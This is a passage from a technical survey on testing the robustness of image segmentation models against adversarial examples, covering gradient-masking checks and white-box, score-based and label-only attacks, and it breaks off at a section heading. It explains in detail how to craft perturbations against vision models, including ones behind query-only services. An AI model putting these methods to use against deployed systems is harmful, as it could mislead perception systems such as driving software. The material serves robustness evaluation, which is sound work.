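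SEA's three runs together do better than that, lowering accuracy to 71.7%. Matyasko and colleagues got it down to 71.2% by combining several runs with different fixed values of $q$. This is reassuring about PIR-AT, because a new family of losses tuned for this kind of model took off only another half a point, whereas DDC-AT lost nearly all its accuracy once somebody changed the attack's loss and optimiser.

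New defences do not always get such a test. Song, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) introduced EroSeg-AT in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. It trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and its attack starts with pixels the model classifies correctly but with low confidence, then spreads to more confident ones. They report robustness at 8/255 under PGD with 10 and 20 steps and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older gradient method from image classification. Their best DeepLabv3 model for Pascal VOC kept an mIoU of 39.9% after 10 steps of PGD and 26.6% after 20. Those scores are higher than DDC-AT's with PSPNet at the same step counts, but they fall just as steeply, and the tests stop at 20 steps.

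## Checking whether the gradients can be trusted

SEA and the other white-box attacks follow the model's gradients, so gradient masking can make a weak model score well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and by working around it, the researchers broke six of them completely and one partially.

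### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unreliable gradients. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because some step of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. The rounding in JPEG compression is one such step. *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise in very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly feeds a network its own output. The derivative of such a computation is the product of the derivatives of its steps, so fifty steps with a derivative of 0.5 each give about $10^{-15}$, and fifty with a derivative of 2 give about $10^{15}$.

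A defence that uses rounding can remove the gradient and leave the decision almost unchanged. For example, a model might label a grey pixel with value $v = 101$ "road" as long as the score $s = 107 - v$ is positive. Without rounding, the derivative of the score is −1, so FGSM raises the value, and a budget of 6 is enough to reach 107, where the label flips.

Now suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before passing it to the model. The model receives 100 for any value from 95 up to 105, so the score stays at 7 and its derivative is zero. FGSM and PGD, starting from the original image, therefore leave the pixel at 101 however large the budget is. But at 105 the rounded value jumps to 110, the score drops to −3 and the label flips. The defence blocks these attacks, but it also reduces the change needed to flip the label from 6 to 4. Rounding to tens can move the flipping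 point by at most 5 in either direction.

An attacker who ignored gradients would probably beat this defence with a few random guesses. With a budget of 6, the pixel can take any value from 95 to 107, and a sixth of that range lies above 105.

### Five checks

One of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list is that random guesses can beat PGD. The table presents the five signs as checks, and its last column gives the results for an adversarially trained image classifier that passed them all, from *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024).

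| Expected result | Reason | Accuracy left on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps beat one | An attack that recomputes the gradient can correct its course. If it does worse, it is probably stuck. | 76.31% after 1 step, 43.65% after 20 |
| A larger budget does more damage | Every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. | 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 |
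| An unlimited budget drives accuracy to zero | The attacker can replace the whole picture. | 0% at 255/255 |
| White-box attacks beat black-box ones | An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. | 43.65% white-box, 59.17% by transfer |
| Random noise finds nothing that the gradient attack missed | Blind sampling should be a much worse search. | No successes in 100 samples per surviving image |

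The last result is weak evidence because it used fewer than the 100,000 samples that Athalye and colleagues suggest as a minimum. To check that an attack has converged, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps, which should not make it noticeably more successful. They also warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist.

On segmentation models, failing one of these checks does not always mean that the gradients are masked. Arnab and colleagues attacked an undefended PSPNet on Cityscapes at a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. One step of FGSM cut the IoU to 2.8%, while 20 steps of iterated FGSM cut it only to 5.7%. At a budget of 8, the iterated attack was stronger, as is usual, with an IoU of 8.9% after ten steps against 16.0% after one. They suspected that something about the dataset made single steps so effective. The settings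 may also have contributed, because each step moved a colour value by only 1, so a value needed 16 of the 20 steps to reach the edge of its allowed range. An evaluator who sees this pattern should try more steps and larger ones before concluding that the model masks its gradients.

The large-budget check works better with mIoU than with pixel accuracy. With a budget of about 128/255, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can then do better than guessing. A segmentation model would return the same map for every grey image, but on Pascal VOC an all-background map still has a high pixel accuracy, while its mIoU is very low. A pixel accuracy of 70% at this budget is therefore possible, although it would clearly indicate a poor attack.

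If a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, the gradients are probably at fault. The opposite result is not strong evidence that the gradients can be trusted, because the black-box attack may simply be weak. *Fluently Lying* (2026) describes an object detector on which transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks did severe damage. It treats this as evidence against gradient masking, but leaves query attacks to future work. Randomised models are a particular problem, because random outputs also confuse an attacker who learns from queries. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles that mask their gradients.

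Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box and black-box attacks on each example as well as on average. For segmentation, that means comparing the model's pixel accuracy on the same image after each attack. A white-box attack can be stronger on average and still be much weaker than a black-box attack on some images, and those are the images to investigate.

### Overconfidence and the CRF layer

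Conditional random fields (CRFs), which are meant to improve accuracy, provide a clear example of gradient masking in segmentation. A CRF refines a label map by encouraging pixels that are close together or similar in colour to take the same label. Mean-field inference approximates this by repeatedly updating the class probabilities at each pixel. CRF-RNN is essentially FCN8s with these updates added as a final layer. When Arnab and colleagues ran untargeted FGSM and its iterated version on Pascal VOC, CRF-RNN was markedly more robust than FCN8s.

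Arnab and colleagues found that robustness increased with confidence. CRF-RNN gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.1%, compared with 95.2% for FCN8s. Because adversarial perturbations tend to look like fine noise, they also tested whether smoothing explained CRF-RNN's robustness by varying the width of the CRF's smoothing filters. Stronger smoothing did not make the model more robust.

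High confidence can make a gradient-based attack fail without changing any labels. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 4 and the other class 0. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct score has size $1 - p_y$, which is about 0.018. Multiplying both scores by ten keeps the label the same but shrinks the derivative to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they can still work when it is very small, but not when it is exactly zero. Attacks on segmentation models probably suffer before the gradient reaches zero, because the most confident pixels contribute almost nothing to the summed gradient and a few uncertain pixels set the direction of the attack.

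Arnab and colleagues then ran two experiments that distinguished masked gradients from actual robustness. In the first, FGSM perturbations computed on FCN8s damaged CRF-RNN's predictions more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. In the second, they ran targeted attacks, which push each pixel towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is close to zero, so the loss is high and the gradient strong. Under these attacks, CRF-RNN and FCN8s barely differed in robustness. Deeplab v2 with a CRF as a post-processing step showed the same pattern.

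They compare the effect to defensive distillation, an earlier defence for classifiers that also raised the model's confidence and so shrank its gradients. The CRF still improves accuracy, raising Deeplab v2's IoU on clean images from 73.9% to 74.9%.

The losses in SEA can have the same problem, because their gradients also vanish as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. An easy precaution is to divide all the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein (2020) did this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

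### Why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack

The same paper introduced AutoAttack, now the standard test for image classifiers. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients. Two of these are versions of APGD with different losses, and the third is FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, a score-based attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. *Square Attack* (2019) describes the attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it never uses a gradient.

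Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail in different ways. Square Attack adds little on a typical adversarially trained model. For instance, it left 53.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, while the better version of APGD left 44.3%. But Square Attack was stronger than APGD on another CIFAR-10 defence, which had a clean accuracy of 79.3% and whose developers had reported 52.4% under attack. Square Attack left 20.4%, the two versions of APGD left 40.0% and 32.3%, and FAB did not lower the accuracy at all.

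Researchers still check for gradient masking by comparing black-box attacks with gradient attacks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) concludes that two earlier classifier defences, CAAA and SODEF, mask their gradients, because black-box attacks worked better against them than AutoAttack's gradient attacks did.

Adding one black-box attack does not catch every case. The 2024 classifier defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and uses a rule called CrossMax to combine predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that 500 steps of PGD run directly on the defence left 54.0%. When they attacked a version that used a plain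 average instead of CrossMax and tested the resulting images on the real defence, accuracy fell to 32.6%. As with the CRF, an attack that ignored the final component worked better than one that used its gradients. An attack fully adapted to the defence left about 11%.

This defence's gradients were useful over long distances but unreliable within the budget that mattered. It had also seemed to pass a version of the large-budget check, because an attack aimed at "cat" with no limit on the perturbation produced cat-like features. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they saw a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once they fixed the defence's random choices.

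Another test checks the attack rather than the model. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness. An evaluator could build a similar test for a segmentation model.

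### What SEA leaves out

SEA has no black-box attack equivalent to Square Attack, which has itself done poorly on segmentation. Croce and colleagues consider designing an efficient and effective black-box attack on segmentation a separate research question and leave it to future work. They acknowledge that without one, gradient masking can inflate SEA's scores, but say that masking is typically not a problem for adversarially trained models, the kind for which they recommend SEA.

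Evidence from classifiers mostly supports trusting the gradients of adversarially trained models. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, only two did not obfuscate their gradients, and both used adversarial training. The exception is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest or joint strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST models tested. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model to 88.6%, two points lower than the best gradient attack did. Even this small gap suggests that the model's gradients are not fully useful.

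Whether a segmentation model's gradients can be trusted depends on the kind of adversarial training it has had. They seem trustworthy for PIR-AT, which passes the large-budget check. Trusting them is riskier after half-clean training such as DDC-AT. Halmosi and Jelasity suspected DDC-AT of obscuring the gradients, although better white-box attacks were enough to expose its weakness.

A limited literature search found no segmentation defence that withstood a strong white-box attack but fell to a black-box one. The CRF layer comes closest, but it resisted only a weak white-box attack, and targeted white-box attacks removed its advantage. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because the strongest tests of segmentation models, SEA and the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, use only white-box attacks.

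The gap matters most for defences that do not rely on adversarial training. Croce and colleagues mention two that clean the image before passing it to an ordinary segmentation model, one using an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) and the other a Wiener filter (a classical noise-removal method). Their developers tested them only with limited attacks, and stronger attacks have broken similar defences for classifiers. A good SEA score for such a defence would still need confirming with a black-box test.

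## Attacking with the model's per-pixel scores

If a model returns its per-pixel scores, an attacker without the weights can compute the loss that PGD maximises. Each query gives the attacker the value of this loss, summed over all pixels, but not its gradient. An attacker who lacks the true label map can use the model's prediction on the clean image instead.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, divides these attacks into two families. One family estimates the gradient from differences in the loss and then changes the image much as PGD does. The other makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

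The choice between estimating gradients and searching randomly matters to an evaluator who suspects gradient masking, because masking can also defeat an attack that estimates gradients. For example, the earlier defence rounds pixel values to the nearest ten, so small changes leave the score the same and the estimated gradient is zero too. A random search can make larger changes.

### Estimating the gradient

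The most direct method changes one input value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, query the model with the $i$-th value raised by a small amount $h$ and again with it lowered by $h$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is accurate, but it takes two queries per input value. For Inception-v3, a classifier that takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. A street scene of 1024 × 512 pixels would require about 3.1 million, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

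Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the slope for only 128 randomly chosen input values at a time and update those values straight away. For large images, they first search for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarge it to fit the image, and move to a finer grid when progress slows. They also sample more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot, which tend to contain the main object when the target is a classifier. This probably helps less against a segmentation model, because the attack has to change labels across the whole image.

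Natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) applies to classifiers, changes all the input values at once in a random direction. The attacker aims to raise the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of the image. If the noise is $\sigma u$, with $u$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the gradient of that average is

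$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the model, so the attacker can approximate it by querying the model on, say, 100 noisy copies of the image and averaging. This estimate is much cruder than ZOO's but needs far fewer queries.

An attack can succeed with only a crude estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. At a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 13/255, the attack fooled a classifier on more than 60% of images.

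They also proved that, with few queries, NES does almost as well as least squares, the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice an attacker does know something about it, because the gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar (their cosine similarity was about 0.9) and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

Their bandit attack, named after problems in which a player learns only the payoff of the action just taken, uses both facts. The attack keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient. In each round, it draws a random direction $u$ and makes two altered copies of $v$, one tilted towards $u$ and one away from it. It tests each copy by moving the image slightly in that direction, which takes two queries in total, and shifts $v$ towards the copy that raised the loss more. Then it moves the image along $v$. The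 estimate carries over to the next round and has a single value for each square tile of pixels, so there is far less to estimate.

On Inception-v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, it used an average of 1,735 queries, compared with 703 for the bandit attack.

### Searching at random

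The simplest random search is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It picks a random direction from a fixed, mutually perpendicular set, made up of either single pixel values or the wave patterns that JPEG uses. It tries adding a small step in that direction, then subtracting it if adding didn't help, and keeps a change only if it lowers the probability of the correct class. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon$ give a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ (*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). *Square Attack* criticizes SimBA because each step is small and no later step can undo a bad one. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) applies SimBA to a segmentation model that outlines objects without naming their class.

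Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, successful perturbations usually change every value by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so an attacker can search over signs alone. SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, keeps each flip that raises the loss, and then repeats with smaller blocks.

For example, an attack might change two grey pixels by $a$ and $b$, each by at most 4 in either direction, to maximize a loss of $3a-b$. The search starts at $(4,4)$, where the loss is 8. Flipping both signs gives −8 and flipping only the first gives −16, so the attack rejects both. Flipping only the second gives 16, the largest loss possible within the budget. The search finds it in four queries without estimating any slopes.

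A set of transferred attacks produced an error rate of 33.4% on a classifier trained to resist transfer attacks. SignHunter reached 40.6% on the same classifier after 20 queries and 90.8% after 1,000.

*Square Attack* also changes each value by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, but places its blocks at random. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. At each step it picks a random square and sets each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It keeps the change only if the loss improves.

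The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. In a run of 10,000 steps, the area of each new square halves eight times, after steps 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If each square covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image at first, its sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

On a segmentation model, perturbing a small square of the image affects few of the pixels in the total loss, and the effects on those pixels may conflict. This probably helps explain why Square Attack has done poorly on segmentation.

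*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of the blocks. It flips signs within superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. On 19 ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, most of them adversarially trained, its success rate after 1,000 queries was on average 2.1 percentage points above the best of four older attacks. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the idea might suit segmentation, but so far the results are for classifiers.

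*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin rectangles over 1–2% of the image, with no limit on how much a painted pixel changes. The attack adds rectangles one at a time, then tries replacing each of them. With a nominal area of 2%, it fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 98.4% of images and needed 796 rounds of queries on average. Adapting it to segmentation would require leaving the painted pixels out of the score, since they no longer show the original object.

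### A two-point estimator for segmentation

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, designed a gradient-estimating attack specifically for segmentation. As in NES, they replace the loss with an average over nearby perturbations:

$$\hat L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(\delta+\gamma v)\big]$$

The vector $v$ comes from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and $\gamma$ sets how far the attack looks around the current perturbation. For small $\gamma$ the average is close to the loss itself. A standard result gives its gradient in terms of random directions $u$ of length 1, where $N$ is the number of input values:

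$$\nabla \hat L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\frac{N}{\gamma}\,L(\delta+\gamma u)\,u\Big]$$

An attacker could sample one $u$, make one query and use the result as an estimate. But $-u$ is as likely as $u$, so the same gradient also equals the average of $-\frac{N}{\gamma}L(\delta-\gamma u)\,u$. Taking the mean of the two expressions gives the two-point estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{N}{2\gamma}\big(L(\delta+\gamma u)-L(\delta-\gamma u)\big)\,u$$

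The earlier loss $3a-b$ has true gradient $(3,-1)$. If $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a step of $\gamma$ along $u$ changes the loss by $\gamma(1.8-0.8)=\gamma$, and a step the other way changes it by $-\gamma$, so the difference is $2\gamma$. With $N=2$, the factor in front of $u$ is $\frac{2}{2\gamma}\cdot 2\gamma = 2$, and the estimate is $(1.2,\,1.6)$.

The second component has the wrong sign, but following the estimate still raises the loss, because $3\times1.2-1.6=2$ is positive. A perpendicular direction, $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, gives the estimate $(4.8,\,-3.6)$, and the mean of the two estimates is exactly $(3,\,-1)$.

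The same holds for the average over all directions. For any $u=(u_a,u_b)$, the estimate is $2(3u_a-u_b)(u_a,u_b)$. Over the whole circle, $u_a^2$ and $u_b^2$ each average ½, and $u_a u_b$ averages zero, so the mean estimate is $(3,-1)$.

The second query is worth making because it removes the constant part of the loss. Suppose the loss is $10+3a-b$ and $\gamma=0.01$. For the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the one-point formula gives about $(1201,\,1602)$, while the two-point formula gives $(1.2,\,1.6)$. The huge one-point estimates would cancel out over enough directions, but an attack that moves after each estimate would take large, erratic steps.

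Even the two-point estimate is very noisy on a real image. With 100,000 pixels and three colour channels, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.0015. The errors partly cancel over many rounds. If the loss were linear, the sum of 15,000 estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with the true gradient.

### PBGD and the weighting by certified radius

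Projected bandit gradient descent (PBGD) puts this estimate into the PGD loop. Each round draws one random direction, makes two queries and updates the perturbation:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi(\delta+\alpha\,\hat g)$$

The symbols $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ mean the same as in PGD. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Unlike the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, it draws its directions over every input value and keeps no running estimate of the gradient, so it does not use the similarity between neighbouring pixels or successive steps.

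A second version, CR-PBGD, gives more weight to pixels that look easy to flip. Qu and colleagues measure this with the certified radius, a distance within which a noise-averaged version of the model provably keeps its label. The attacker queries $M$ noisy copies of the image and averages the class probabilities at each pixel. If $p_n$ is the highest average probability at pixel $n$, the radius and the pixel's weight in the loss are

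$$cr_n = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_n), \qquad w_n = \frac{1}{1+\exp(a\,cr_n+b)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In effect, the weight depends on confidence and is meant to favour undecided pixels, as the Jensen-Shannon loss in SEA does.

Anyone reimplementing the attack should check the scale of the radius. With the paper's values of $\sigma=0.001$, $a=2$ and $b=-4$, a pixel at 50% confidence gets a weight of 0.9820 and a pixel at 99% gets 0.9819, so the weighting has almost no effect. If the radius is measured in units of $\sigma$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.34, which fits the description much better.

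### Results on three models

Qu and colleagues attacked PSPNet on Pascal VOC (94.4% clean pixel accuracy), HRNet on Cityscapes (95.2%) and PSANet on ADE20K (79.4%). They ran CR-PBGD for 15,000 rounds. It uses eight noisy copies and recomputes the weights every 16 rounds, so it averages 2.5 queries per round, or 37,500 per image. For a fair comparison, they gave PBGD enough extra rounds to make the same number of queries.

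The default budgets were 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$, about 13/255, and 10 in $\ell_2$, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 500 × 375-pixel photograph, an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 allows every colour value to change by about 3.4/255.

CR-PBGD lowered accuracy more than PBGD did on all three models. The table gives the pixel accuracy of PSPNet on Pascal VOC under $\ell_2$ attacks. CR-PGD is the white-box version, which uses the same weights with the true gradient. FastADT is a quick form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks.

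| Model | Attack | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | CR-PBGD (black-box) | 61.7% | 52.9% | 45.5% |
| Undefended | CR-PGD (white-box) | 17.9% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| FastADT | CR-PBGD (black-box) | not reported | 71.5% | not reported |
| FastADT | CR-PGD (white-box) | 58.5% | 45.6% | 36.2% |

At a budget of 10, the model scored 77.4% under NES and 76.9% under the one-point estimator, both slightly above the score of a model that labels everything background. CR-PBGD lowered the score far more than either. NES with paired directions averages estimates similar to those CR-PBGD uses, so part of NES's disadvantage may come from using 100 samples for each step and taking fewer steps.

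The gap to the white-box attack is even larger. CR-PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 30.9% with a budget of only 1.5 and 50 steps. The black-box attack in the table's last column reduced it only to 45.5%, with ten times that budget and 37,500 queries.

### The tests on defended models

Qu and colleagues ran their main tests of defences with the white-box CR-PGD, to avoid giving a false sense of security. They compared FastADT with SegCertify, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an image to certify the label of each pixel. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 10, SegCertify kept 21.9% accuracy on Pascal VOC, 26.3% on Cityscapes and 17.5% on ADE20K. FastADT kept 41.4%, 45.6% and 29.2%. (The 41.4% for Pascal VOC conflicts with the 45.6% in the table, which comes from another experiment in the same paper with the same model and budget.)

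They also tried training on images attacked with CR-PGD instead of ordinary attacks. At the three budgets in the table, this raised FastADT's accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.5 points.

FastADT is the only defence tested with a black-box attack, under which it keeps 71.5% accuracy. Its accuracy is at least 26 points lower under the white-box attack, so an evaluator who ran only the black-box attack would overestimate its robustness. The black-box attack is also too weak to rule out gradient masking.

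### What the guarantee is worth

Qu and colleagues also offer a proof that PBGD approaches the best possible attack as the number of queries grows. The proof concerns regret, which is meant to measure how far the attack falls short of the best fixed perturbation, summed over $T$ rounds. They bound it by

$$R(T) \le N^{3/2}\,\hat C\,\sqrt{T}$$

where $\hat C$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Dividing by $T$ gives an average shortfall of at most $N^{3/2}\hat C/\sqrt{T}$ per round, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

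The bound says nothing until it falls below the shortfall that even the worst attack could have. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 10, any two permitted perturbations are at most 20 apart, so their losses differ by at most $20\hat C$. For a grey image of 100,000 pixels, $N^{3/2}$ is about 32 million, and the bound reaches $20\hat C$ when

$$T = \frac{N^3}{20^2} = \frac{10^{15}}{400} = 2.5\times10^{12}$$

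That is 5 trillion queries for one image, or about 160 years at a thousand queries per second. For a colour image, $N$ is three times as large, so the number of queries is 27 times as large. The experiments used 37,500 queries.

The theorem also sets the probe distance to $\gamma = N^{3/2}/(6\sqrt{T})$. For the same grey image and 15,000 rounds, this is about 43,000. An all-black and an all-white image are only 316 apart, so a practical attack can't use that setting.

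A more basic problem is that the definition of regret, as printed, subtracts the highest possible loss from the loss the attack achieves. The result can never be positive, so the bound holds for any attack, including one that leaves the image unchanged. Reversing the subtraction gives a meaningful quantity, but then the theorem's assumption of convexity is the wrong condition, because convexity helps with minimising a loss and the attacker is maximising one.

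A one-variable example shows why. Suppose the budget keeps $a$ between $-4$ and $4$, and the loss is the larger of $-a$ and $3a-6$, which is convex. At $a=0$, the loss increases as $a$ decreases, so the attack moves to $a=-4$ and stops with a loss of 4. The maximum loss is 6, at $a=4$, but more queries will not get the attack there.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the optimum of a non-convex loss is generally intractable, and they follow earlier work in assuming convexity for their proof. The evidence for PBGD is therefore the accuracies they measured, which do not depend on the proof.

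### What a service would have to return

The attack, as Qu and colleagues run it, needs the probability of every class at every pixel. For a 500 × 375 photograph and 21 classes, that is about 3.9 million numbers per query. At four bytes per number, 37,500 queries would return about 590 gigabytes for a single image.

An attacker could succeed without seeing the scores for every class at each pixel. The probability of the most probable class is almost enough, because it equals the probability of the correct class while the pixel is still classified correctly. Even the mIoU can serve as feedback, since the estimator requires only one number per query.

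The scores also have to be precise, since the attacker compares the losses of two nearly identical images. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, many of the differences disappear. Saving the image as an ordinary file would also erase ZOO's step of 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level. PBGD would need a $\gamma$ of about 3, almost a third of the default budget, to change a typical colour value of a 500 × 375 image by one full level.

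Qu and colleagues name Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai as real systems that return confidence scores, but they cite both as image classification services. They give no example of a public segmentation service that returns scores for each pixel. Developers testing their own model already have these scores, so their practical limit is computing time.

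## Attacking with the predicted label map alone

A segmentation service can keep its scores private, but its customers still need the label map. Collecting labels also requires little data transfer. At one byte each, the 2.1 million labels of a 2048 × 1024 street scene take up about 2 megabytes, so 50 queries return about 100 megabytes. The score-based attack by Qu and colleagues needs about 590 gigabytes for one much smaller photograph.

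The standard method for attacking image classifiers using only their predicted labels works badly on segmentation models, and the attacks that do work use little of it.

### Why boundary attacks fail

Most label-only attacks on classifiers start, like the Boundary Attack, from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and then shrink the distortion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe this in terms of a distance. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a classifier $F$ and a direction $v$, let

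$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : F(x + r v) \neq y\}$$

The distance $g(v)$ is how far the attacker must move along $v$ before the label changes. The attacker finds it by binary search, halving the distance and then moving closer to the original image if the label is still wrong, or further away if it is right again. The attacker then adjusts $v$ to reduce $g(v)$, and succeeds once the distance fits within the perturbation budget. One such attack, RayS, uses only directions whose entries are each +1 or −1. Like SignHunter, it flips signs block by block, but it keeps a flip if that brings the boundary closer.

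The search has to stay near the boundary because a classifier's label typically changes only there, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out. A query anywhere else returns the label the attacker already knew.

A segmentation model has a separate boundary for every pixel, so binary search has no single crossing point to find. Suppose four pixels change label along some direction, at distances of 2, 5, 9 and 14. At a distance of 16 all four are wrong, but if the budget is 8, shrinking the perturbation to fit restores two of them. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, saw the same effect with random noise on real models. Very strong noise made the mIoU tiny, but it rose again as they reduced the noise.

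An evaluator can create a single boundary by choosing a threshold for success. In the example, "at least half the pixels wrong" puts the crossing point at 5. Liu and colleagues did this with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without naming them, by counting an attack as successful if the IoU fell below 0.5. Their own boundary attack succeeded on 36.0% of images within 50 queries and 68.0% within 1,000. ADBA, an older attack of the same family, succeeded on 4.5% and 43.5%. Boundary attacks can therefore work on segmentation with a threshold, but they look for the smallest perturbation that crosses it, without trying to do further damage.

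In one respect, a label map helps an attacker more than a classifier's single label does. Among hundreds of thousands of pixels, some are nearly always close to a decision boundary, so even a small change to the image flips a few labels. The attacker can therefore start from the clean image, stay within the perturbation budget throughout, and measure progress by counting mislabeled pixels.

### Pixels that change back

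The simplest attack of this kind is Random Attack, Chen and colleagues' baseline. At each step it adds random noise of at most $\epsilon/16$ to every colour value, clips the result to the budget, and keeps the change only if the image's score falls. Chen and colleagues tried pixel accuracy and single-image mIoU as the score. mIoU worked better, but the attack soon stopped making progress with either.

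Their explanation is that successive changes interfere with each other. Gu and colleagues had already seen pixels return to the correct class during white-box attacks, and the same happens here. In the earlier example of two grey pixels, the first label flips when $2a-b>5$ and the second when $2b-a>5$, with a budget of 4. An attack that sets $a=4$ and leaves $b=0$ flips the first label. If it then raises $b$ to 4 to attack the second, both expressions equal 4, so the first label reverts and the second does not flip.

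Updating only part of the image at a time should reduce interference. Chen and colleagues compared segmentation maps after updates of four shapes. Whole-image noise and overlapping patches left the outlines of objects mostly intact. Non-overlapping patches destroyed many of the outlines but were visible as coloured blocks. Thin lines did even more damage and were harder to see. A line covers few of an object's pixels, but segmentation networks combine information from distant parts of the image, so a local change can affect labels elsewhere.

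They also restricted the noise to the two extreme values, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. On PSPNet for Cityscapes, this change alone lowered the mIoU after 50 queries of Random Attack from 48.81% to 33.57%. Part of that gain comes from making the noise as large as allowed. Otherwise, the sum of 50 random steps of at most $\epsilon/16$ is typically only about a quarter of $\epsilon$, even if the attack accepts every step.

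### Discrete Linear Attack, step by step

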